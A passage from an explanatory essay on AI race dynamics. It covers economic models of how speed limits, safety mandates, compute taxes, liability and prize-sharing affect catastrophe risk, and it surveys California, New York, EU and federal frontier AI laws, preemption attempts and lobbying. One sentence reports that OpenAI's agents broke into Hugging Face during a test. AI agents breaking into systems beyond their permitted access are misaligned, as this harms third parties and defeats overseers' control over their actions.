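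The sceptical reading doesn't explain why Anthropic held Mythos back even though this reduced its lead, or why it delayed a model in November when no incident had prompted it. Companies can therefore restrain themselves for reasons other than embarrassment. But each of these decisions delayed only one company's models, by weeks or months, and none led a rival to delay its own. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint lasts because each firm expects the other to respond to it, and so far there is little sign that rivals do.

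The January deadline will test Anthropic more than the first six weeks did. If its safety work isn't ready by then, the company will have to choose between keeping its promise to wait longer and catching up with Google, which will have been releasing models in the meantime.

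## What a binding rule changes, and which kinds of rule slow a race

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 slowed only Anthropic. A common rule, a limit that binds every competitor, would have delayed its rivals too and left the order of the race unchanged. Gan's model, in which any lab's research can ruin all the others, gives an idea of how much that difference could matter.

### What a month of delay costs

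The model covers the period between AI that can do all of a lab's programming and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. Each lab uses 5% of it for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and capability research. Putting more into capability research ends the period sooner but usually raises the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards.

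A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of labs, here 3.
- r is the rate at which labs discount later income, 0.25% a month.
- κ (kappa) measures how much winning depends on arriving early. At 0.075, each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%.
- π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, here one half.

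The Nr part is 0.75% and the rest is 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, the hurdle is just r, or 0.25% a month.

Suppose each of three evenly matched labs will be worth 100 at the end, and the winner gets another 300. Each lab then expects 200 if there is no disaster. If one lab alone delays by a month, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.7%, so it loses about 5, plus another 0.5 from the wait itself. The delay also makes the world safer, but it reduces only the third of the danger that comes from that lab's own research. The lab breaks even only if a month's delay by all three labs would cut the cumulative hazard by about 8.3%. If all three do delay, their odds of winning don't change, and each loses only 0.5 while getting the benefit of the full reduction.

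### One lab's restraint and everyone's

These are the model's main results:

| Situation | Share of compute for capability research | Months to the end | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One lab cuts its share to 0.06%, and two rivals respond | 35% (the rivals) | 20 (the rivals) | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
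| Three labs compete, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule at the pace that is best for the labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

By month 69, even a research share of 0.06% gives each lab more than three times the computing power that a racing lab used for research at the start, because each lab's total computing power has grown nearly 3,000-fold.

The lab that holds back alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Its rivals slow down too, but they still spend over a third of their compute on getting ahead. When one of three evenly matched labs slows slightly, the other two slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each lab is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With four labs, the prize has to be more than eight times what each lab is worth without it.

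Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. In their model, a credible commitment to caution should make competitors more cautious too (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). In both models, the commitment has to be credible. Anthropic's six-week delay is a poor test of either model because the company could make up some of the lost time.

The row with the 12-month limit is the most relevant if a foreign rival would catch up during a longer delay. Its 47% risk assumes that labs still devote only 5% of their compute to safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same basic assumptions about danger and learning to study how a single lab could use the year better. The lab first puts all its compute into safety research, then develops at the racing pace. Its compute quadruples in a year, so after the year's delay it can match that pace with an eighth of its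 compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety.

This plan leaves an 8% risk even if safety research is roughly 30% less productive than the baseline assumes. But customers receive nothing for the first two years, and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five. A company with Anthropic's computing bills could hardly survive two years without sales, so a government that wanted this plan would probably have to pay for it.

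### Why a safety mandate can speed up the race

Suppose a law makes every lab put 25% of its compute into safety research but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, the labs then raise capability research from 50% of their compute to the remaining 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. If they had kept capability research at 50%, the paper's formulas would give a risk of about 46%. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the risk is 4.1%.

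The labs speed up because safety knowledge makes every later AI model less dangerous, so another month of waiting removes less danger than before. A month of waiting that barely met the 8.3% threshold no longer does. This effect is probably exaggerated, because the modeled labs care only about their position at the end and lose nothing by abandoning their customers, while a real company would lose revenue.

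Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord. Its audits might lead labs to do more or better safety work, but they don't limit speed, so every lab still gains as much from hurrying. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but wouldn't change the incentive to hurry. The model doesn't measure how often auditors would catch dangerous mistakes, and catching them may be the accord's main benefit.

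A rule can therefore reduce danger without slowing anyone down. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should look for such rules first, and that safer development doesn't have to be slower. The 25% mandate partly supports their view, because it lowers risk by 21 points while the race gets faster, but it leaves most of the danger in place.

Full and immediate publication, which Gan considers, would slow the race even without a speed limit. The κ part of the hurdle would disappear because no lab could improve its odds, and Nr would shrink to r because a lab that slowed down would get the whole reduction in danger instead of a third. The hurdle would then be the same as under a common rule. But if labs published three months late, a discovery would still raise the discovering lab's odds against each rival by up to 25%, and part of the race would return.

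### How much weight the numbers can bear

The 75% risk, the 18 months and the three labs come from an illustration in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published in August 2026. These figures are the group's judgments, not measurements.

Gan also assumes how fast labs race, setting κ so that racing labs choose to spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore shows how much a head start would have to matter for labs to race this hard, but not whether real labs do. If κ were half as large, racing labs would spend only 8% on capability research and the risk would be 49%.

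The effect is smaller when the starting risk is lower. If racing brings a 25% risk, the hurdle for a racing lab is 1.7% a month and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below a starting risk of about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed speed. The results also depend on safety research being productive. If labs learned nothing while they waited, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down.

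The model also leaves out any danger after the end of the period. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra and wrote the simulation code under the author's direction. The exact figures deserve little confidence, but the finding that the contest for the prize drives much of the danger is more robust. When Gan varied the inputs one at a time, removing the advantage of speed closed between 69% and 96% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. That share falls to 39% in the baseline if the labs first start taking into account all the danger they cause.

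### When regulation wastes benefits

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, find that a safety rule can do more harm than good. In their model, developers compete in pairs, choose whether to take precautions, and tend to copy whoever earns more. Skipping precautions makes a developer s times as fast but gives it a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

If the prize is near and much larger than everyday income, developers as a group are better off with precautions when

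p > 1 − 1/s

but they come to prefer precautions by copying each other only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Both figures come from setting the prize at 100 and calculating what each developer earns, on average, in the time a careful one needs to finish a race. A careful developer facing a careless one earns nothing.

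| Risk of a setback | Each earns if both take precautions | Each earns if neither does | A careless developer earns against a careful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

At a 20% risk, a rule that enforced precautions would lower each developer's payoff by 10. At 50%, it would raise each payoff by 12.5. Developers wouldn't take precautions at that level without the rule, because skipping them gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does. At 90%, most developers learn to take precautions anyway, so the rule changes little.

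Regulation helps in a wider range of conditions when there are more competitors, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who skips precautions and wins. If the prize is far away, everyday income matters more and developers are mostly careful without a rule. Close monitoring can then keep them from taking risks that would have been worthwhile.

A 20% chance of failure is acceptable when failure would ruin only the project's owner. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which competitors share the setback, and the thresholds for a nearby prize stayed the same. But even in that version, nobody outside the race loses anything. At a 20% risk, the two developers together gain 20 by skipping precautions, so the rule would be worth having if outsiders' expected losses exceeded 20.

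Han and colleagues would leave developers alone at a 25% risk, whereas the labs in Gan's model would still benefit from slowing down together. Much of the disagreement comes from how much each model assumes developers lose by waiting. In Gan's model, a month's delay lowers the industry's value by 0.25%. In Han and colleagues' model, careful developers earn a third less per year than careless ones would if nothing went wrong. People who expect enormous benefits from AI soon will find the second assumption more natural, and they should also require a higher risk before supporting a speed limit.

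### Dearer computing and subsidies

A government can also change what developers pay for computing power, through taxes or subsidies. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and split it between performance and safety. When the developers are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α/β

Here safety means the odds that a developer causes no disaster. α is the percentage by which safety improves when a developer spends 1% more compute on it, and β is the corresponding percentage for performance. θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%.

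In an example where α and β are both 0.5, the odds that all goes well start at 4 to 1, an 80% chance. A tax then leads developers to cut spending on both safety and performance to a quarter, which halves performance. If θ is 1.5, the chance that all goes well rises to 85%, because weaker models are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, it falls to 74%, because the loss of safety research outweighs the benefit of weaker models. Researchers know far less about how safety scales with compute than about how performance does, so in this model it is uncertain whether a general tax on compute would improve safety.

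Subsidies also have mixed effects on safety. A modest discount on compute for one developer can lower safety by intensifying the race. A huge discount makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals give up any real hope of winning and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. But a discount that large would also give one company the kind of dominance that makes an abuse of power more likely.

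If a policy helps the more cautious developer, its rival may cut corners to keep up. When higher performance makes safety much harder, it is often better to help the developer that is already more productive, because a wider lead reduces the pressure on it. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them in general. They also cite a 2021 model by Han and others in which taxes on unsafe work and subsidies for safe work can each reduce risk, but only the taxes can suppress useful innovation.

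The economist Wioletta Dziuda, who worked with Bueno de Mesquita, suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. She argues in the Harris School of Public Policy article that with fewer rivals, extra resources can go to safety as well as speed.

### What different rules act on

A law can leave the prize for being first intact and still limit what developers may do to win it. The main kinds of rule differ in this respect and in how developers could get around them:

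| Kind of rule | Does it change the reward for being first? | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of tests and incidents | No | Interpret vague reporting duties narrowly |
| Testing before release | Only if a failed test delays the model | Keep using the model in-house |
| Testing before training or internal use | Yes, if it stops a leader from using its best model to pull further ahead | Describe AI research as something else |
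| Limits on compute for research | Usually not, but they limit how fast anyone can go | Relabel research or move it outside the company |
| Liability | It can offset the reward if damages are large enough | Go bankrupt |
| Subsidies | A large one can take rivals out of contention, while a small one may intensify the race | Spend the money on performance |

Disclosure can still help developers that already want to slow down together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes reports on how companies use their data centres, alongside advance approval of projects and checks before release. Reporting duties depend on clear definitions of what must be reported. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical"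 incident.

Testing before release slows a race only if someone can stop the release. The institute criticises a proposed American scheme in which a federal testing centre would evaluate every frontier model but couldn't block any of them. Developers could also release a model if the centre missed its deadline, so the rule's effect would depend on the centre's staffing.

Even an effective test doesn't change the order in which models arrive if every new model has to wait three months. If only a model that fails has to wait, the delay lowers its developer's odds against each rival by about 20% in Gan's model, which gives developers a commercial reason to pass the first time. But none of this applies to a model its developer never releases, such as the one Anthropic's staff were using in August.

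A rule can reach such models only if it covers training or internal use. AI Futures Project suggests making companies wait nine months after they finish training a model before using it for AI research, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. The public could then often use a model before the company's own researchers did. The rule would slow development most if AI was greatly speeding up research, and very little if sceptics of recursive self-improvement were right. Auditors would have to decide which work counted as AI research, and companies would be tempted to use any exemption for safety work to do other research.

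Limits on compute slow a race most directly. A proposal from AI Futures Project would reserve at least 70% of each company's compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In Gan's model, cutting every lab's research share of compute from 50% to 5% would lengthen the timeline from 18 months to about 33 and lower the risk from 75% to 40%, even with no additional safety work.

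Companies could get around the 70% requirement by having an outside firm generate training data on their models and buying it back, or by training on customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would ban both, with auditors inside the companies and protection for whistleblowers. It would also make companies publish their safety research, so that any company that passed off capability research as safety work would be giving it to competitors. But a company may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less informative about its real models.

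Fixing shares of compute also adds most of the extra time early on, when models are weaker and the time is less useful. A limit on danger itself could slow companies when it mattered most. AI Futures Project gives the example of allowing each company a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors. That is still a lot of risk, since three companies that each used their full allowance for 18 months would have a combined risk of about 42%. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use such subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.

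If safety research turned out to be less productive than expected, the danger would rise under fixed shares, with no change in dates, while a risk limit would lead to more delay instead. Gan's companion paper gives an example of how long that delay could be. Without any safety research, the final model in the example would be about 57 times too dangerous. Even if a lab devoted all its compute to safety, bringing the danger below the limit would take at least 17 months, and twice as long if the research were half as productive.

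Liability makes developers pay for a disaster but doesn't stop them from wanting to be first. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a penalty above 40 for every violation made slowing down the better choice. Developers owe liability only if a disaster happens, so if the chance of disaster is 20%, liability would have to exceed 200, twice the prize, to have the same effect.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies the "suicide region", where developers race even though they expect to lose by it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains that a shared loss doesn't affect the decision to move first in Tan's model, because a developer suffers it whether it or its rival causes the disaster. Tan finds that in a winner-take-all race, private liability has to reach twice the model's disaster loss to eliminate the region.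 For a large disaster, no developer could pay even half of that.

Tan therefore suggests also requiring the winner to share the prize. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the industry's value lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, a slightly larger drop than from requiring a quarter of all compute to go to safety research.

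## How competition affects which safety laws pass and survive

Since 2024, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have placed legal duties on the leading AI developers. No American legislature has passed limits on research compute or long waits before developers use new models internally, either of which could slow a race. That seems to support the claim that law has little influence on AI development. Competition could weaken law in several ways, all of which have occurred over the same period. Lawmakers have held back for fear of losing the industry, or have stripped bills of their strongest duties. Governments have postponed or cancelled duties that had already passed, and the technology has changed before laws took effect.

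### Fear of losing the industry

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

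Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but he objected mainly to the bill's design. It selected models by size and cost, so strict rules could apply to a harmless use of a large model but not to a dangerous smaller one. The technology trade group CCIA similarly writes in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that Newsom thought the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk.

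Newsom then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a much weaker bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

Officials in Washington worry about losing to China. President Trump has said that regulation would hurt innovation and cede ground to China, according to a summary of New York Times reporting in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026). After it became clear in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Its June order made the reviews voluntary, CSIS reports.

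The White House also discouraged states from passing safety laws. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On February 12, 2026, the administration wrote to a state Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Utah has no frontier developer to lose, so fear of developers leaving can't explain the bill's failure.

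Opposing the White House doesn't seem to have hurt the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back. Many issues affect a primary, but the result is at least a reason to doubt that voters punish lawmakers for regulating AI.

### What amendments remove

In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener announced in July 2025 that SB 53 would make the largest AI companies disclose their safety practices. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement that month for developers to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. Under the law, developers now only have to disclose whether they used one. SB 1047's shutdown requirement didn't return in SB 53 or in any of the newer bills in New York, Illinois or Michigan.

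Lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53, California's AI safety law, according to Jason Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (San Francisco Public Press, 2025). His *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments also left fewer employees protected by the law's whistleblower rules. Governor Gavin Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

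New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through much the same process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required outside evaluation and barred developers from releasing a model that posed too great a risk of catastrophe. That ban was the provision most likely to delay a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on terms that removed both the evaluation requirement and the ban, and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million.

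State bills moved from liability toward transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). CSIS finds that the strictest bills failed while those resembling the companies' existing practice became law. This fits the claim that law has limited influence, but it doesn't show that the strictest bills failed because of the race. Companies in any industry lobby against costs and liability, and SB 53 binds OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alike, so none of them would fall behind the others by complying.

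Colorado legislators weakened the state's 2024 AI Act after xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it, but before any court ruled. The replacement law, signed in May 2026, relies on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the rewrite removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

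### Postponement in Europe

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and policing. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

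The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, saying the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. It also presented the wider package as help for European competitiveness. Parekh recalls French president Emmanuel Macron's worry that Europe could have the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate if all the leading companies were American or Chinese.

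But the postponed duties depend on how a business uses AI. The rules for companies that train general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude stayed on schedule. The delay is therefore good evidence that worries about competition can weaken an AI law, but it does little to show that frontier developers have escaped regulation in Europe.

### Attempts to override the American states

Preemption is the use of national law to cancel or block the laws of states or provinces. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried it repeatedly:

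| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | A provision in the annual defence bill | Failed |
| December 2025 | An executive order creating a task force to sue states and threatening their broadband funding | No court has struck down a state AI law at the task force's request |
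| March 2026 | A White House plan for legislation | Congress has not enacted it |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill | One of its authors is rewriting it to preserve stronger state laws |

In March, David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, explained why the administration wanted to bar states from regulating AI development. He said that 50 different sets of rules would "stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). The plan would still have let states enforce general laws against fraud and protect children.

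Congress opposes preemption less firmly than the 99–1 vote suggests. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the moratorium a "messaging amendment" and told a conference he was "flabbergasted" when the House passed it, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*. But some Republicans do oppose preemption. WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was instrumental in defeating the moratorium.

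In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have faced independent audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers opposed the ban. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a December panel, as reported in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

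The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act in July. As introduced, it would stop states from adding duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are the core of the new state laws. On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let stronger state laws stand. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

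The new Congress may not pass the bill. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. The bill would then need Trump's signature. Obernolte had hoped for a House vote on the package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but the chairman of the committee that handles the FRONTIER Act expected AI legislation to wait until 2027.

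As of early December, no federal statute overrides the states' AI safety laws. EPIC's director Alan Butler argues that neither an executive order nor an agency statement can override them. Lawsuits and threats may still lead states to abandon safety laws or bills without a court ruling, as Colorado's retreat and Utah's failed bill suggest.

Two lawsuits have challenged state AI laws on free-speech grounds, though neither concerns a frontier safety law. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that in September a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI-made nude images while xAI challenges it. Another judge stopped Montana from enforcing a law on political deepfakes, but only against the former state lawmaker and the political action committee that had sued, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing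 AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026).

### When the technology outruns the statute

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, but the act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the European market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test in July 2026, so it is unclear whether the act covers the incident, according to Parekh.

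Numerical thresholds also become outdated. Critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed threshold could miss smaller models that reached dangerous capabilities through more efficient training. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 100 trillion trillion (10^26) operations. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 66 trillion trillion. If that is right, and OpenAI's later adjustments to the model didn't add much, GPT-5 falls below the threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at about 9.7 trillion trillion, is just short of the 10 trillion trillion at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

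Regulators have ways to address models that fall below a law's threshold. CSIS notes that the EU can designate smaller models individually. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer that has trained even one model above California's threshold also remains a frontier developer, so OpenAI wouldn't escape its general duties just because GPT-5 was smaller.

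Lawmaking is slow relative to AI progress, even when a law's definitions remain usable. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that frontier models gain 14 points a year on its index, or about 22 points over those 19 months. That is nearly twice the gap of about 12 points between OpenAI's best model and xAI's in June 2026.

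The best argument for disclosure laws is that a duty to publish a safety plan still applies when a new training method appears, while a requirement to run a specific test might become outdated. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

### What the new laws require

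| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Can it slow a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | No |
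| Illinois SB 315, enacted in 2026 | Frontier developers | Similar duties, plus outside evaluation | Only indirectly, if an audit leads a developer to wait |
| California SB 1119, signed in September 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Assess and reduce risks to children before release | Yes, until the operator finishes its own assessment |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers selling in the EU, with extra duties for models posing systemic risk | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | Yes, the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |

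California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in as revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic. A company might treat California's fine as a minor expense, but it could hardly do the same with the EU's.

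None of these laws has been tested much. California's attorney general doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required, and OpenAI denied it. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement therefore relies on whistleblowers, journalists and the attorney general's suspicions.

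In November, a team led by the Carnegie Endowment still treated California's basic choices as open. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) advises the state on which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The team regards SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policies, and says California will also have to respond to recursive self-improvement.

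SB 53 makes a company's published safety promises legally enforceable, but the company can change them if it publishes the new version and explains why. About two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training. The law lets outsiders see such changes but doesn't prevent them, and it may give companies a reason to promise less from the start.

The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a model developer or ordered a model withdrawn in the four months since it gained the power to do so. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, Parekh reports, and it appointed its 60-member scientific panel in June. Still, the EU rules are the best counterexample to the claim that no law can slow frontier AI development, because an order to withdraw a model would have an immediate commercial cost.

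SB 1119 also goes beyond disclosure, but it covers companion chatbots. It requires age checks and by default limits children to two hours a day with a chatbot, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. California has evidently been willing to regulate products directly when the victims are children and the harm is easy to recognise.

In November, California published recommendations for a stronger safety law, with security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). If legislators enact the emergency powers, the state may be able to intervene in a way SB 53 doesn't allow.

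### How one large market can set terms for others

A developer that leaves a state must still follow its rules unless it also stops selling there. SB 1119, for example, applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a Californian, wherever the company is based.

California, New York and Illinois produce about a quarter of American economic output. A developer with $40 billion in annual US sales, spread in proportion to the states' economies, would make about $10 billion of them in those three. If complying with the three states' safety rules cost $100 million a year, the developer would lose $100 in sales for every dollar it saved by leaving. According to an analysis by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the three states may well shape national policy because many frontier developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

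Some rules are more likely than others to benefit people outside the jurisdiction that passes them. When a company publishes its safety framework to comply with California law, people in Texas can read it too. When a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy one regulator, it has also tested the model it sells elsewhere. But a company can apply a two-hour limit on children's chatbot use in California alone, so that rule protects children elsewhere only if the company chooses to extend the limit.

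Developers have sometimes delayed or withheld products in strict markets. In 2023 Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU almost four months after the first British and American users got it, following privacy questions from the Irish regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld Llama models that can process images as well as text from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulators. Google's delay shows that a developer can release a model later in Europe without slowing down elsewhere.

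Leaving a jurisdiction seems to be rarer. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the coming AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to go. No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters out of California because of SB 53. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned at the December panel that conflicting state rules might lead some services to withdraw, particularly those of smaller businesses. Withdrawal is more plausible for a start-up without California customers than for OpenAI.

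### Few firms to watch, and few to lobby

Because few companies train frontier models, a small agency can watch them closely. If the EU divided its 40 safety staff equally, it could assign eight people to each of five developers, but only two to each of 20. A revenue threshold of $500 million limits the heaviest duties to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, few enough for the regulator to know each one well.

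A concentrated industry can lobby more effectively than a fragmented one. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often organise better than large ones. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $100 million. If four companies share the cost equally, each would gain by spending up to $25 million to stop the rule, even if the others did nothing. With 100 companies, each would have only $1 million at stake and would prefer that someone else paid.

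Technology companies put hundreds of millions of dollars into political action committees in 2025, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). One of the largest, Leading the Future, opposes strict state rules. It started that August with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. So the developers don't all lobby for the same thing, and a single spending figure for the whole industry would hide the split.

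Lobbyists also use economic estimates. CCIA's chief economist calculated that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About 94% of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate assumes that state laws slow adoption significantly, which critics would dispute.

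Industry spending has not always prevented regulation. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad one in 2026 despite a veto request from the trade group CCIA. In an NBC exit poll that November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

Regulators also depend on people the companies want to hire. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic and an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, went to a California state agency. When few people understand frontier models, the experts who help write a law may soon work for the companies it covers. These moves aren't evidence that anyone changed their advice to get a job.

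### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026, he attacked the proposed standards body for frontier developers as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the agencies where American drivers queue for licences. He expected the body to delay releases and help China win the AI race. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reproduces both remarks.

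On September 13, a day after Amodei called for slower progress, Sacks argued in a post that Anthropic and OpenAI were a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. If they demanded their preferred regulations first, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post in full.

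Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits could lead to regulatory capture because they cost much the same whatever a company's size, so large companies can afford them more easily than start-ups. As a precedent, the column cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which it says approved no new major airline in 40 years. It also accuses Amodei of favouring audits over liability, which would rise with the harm his products caused.

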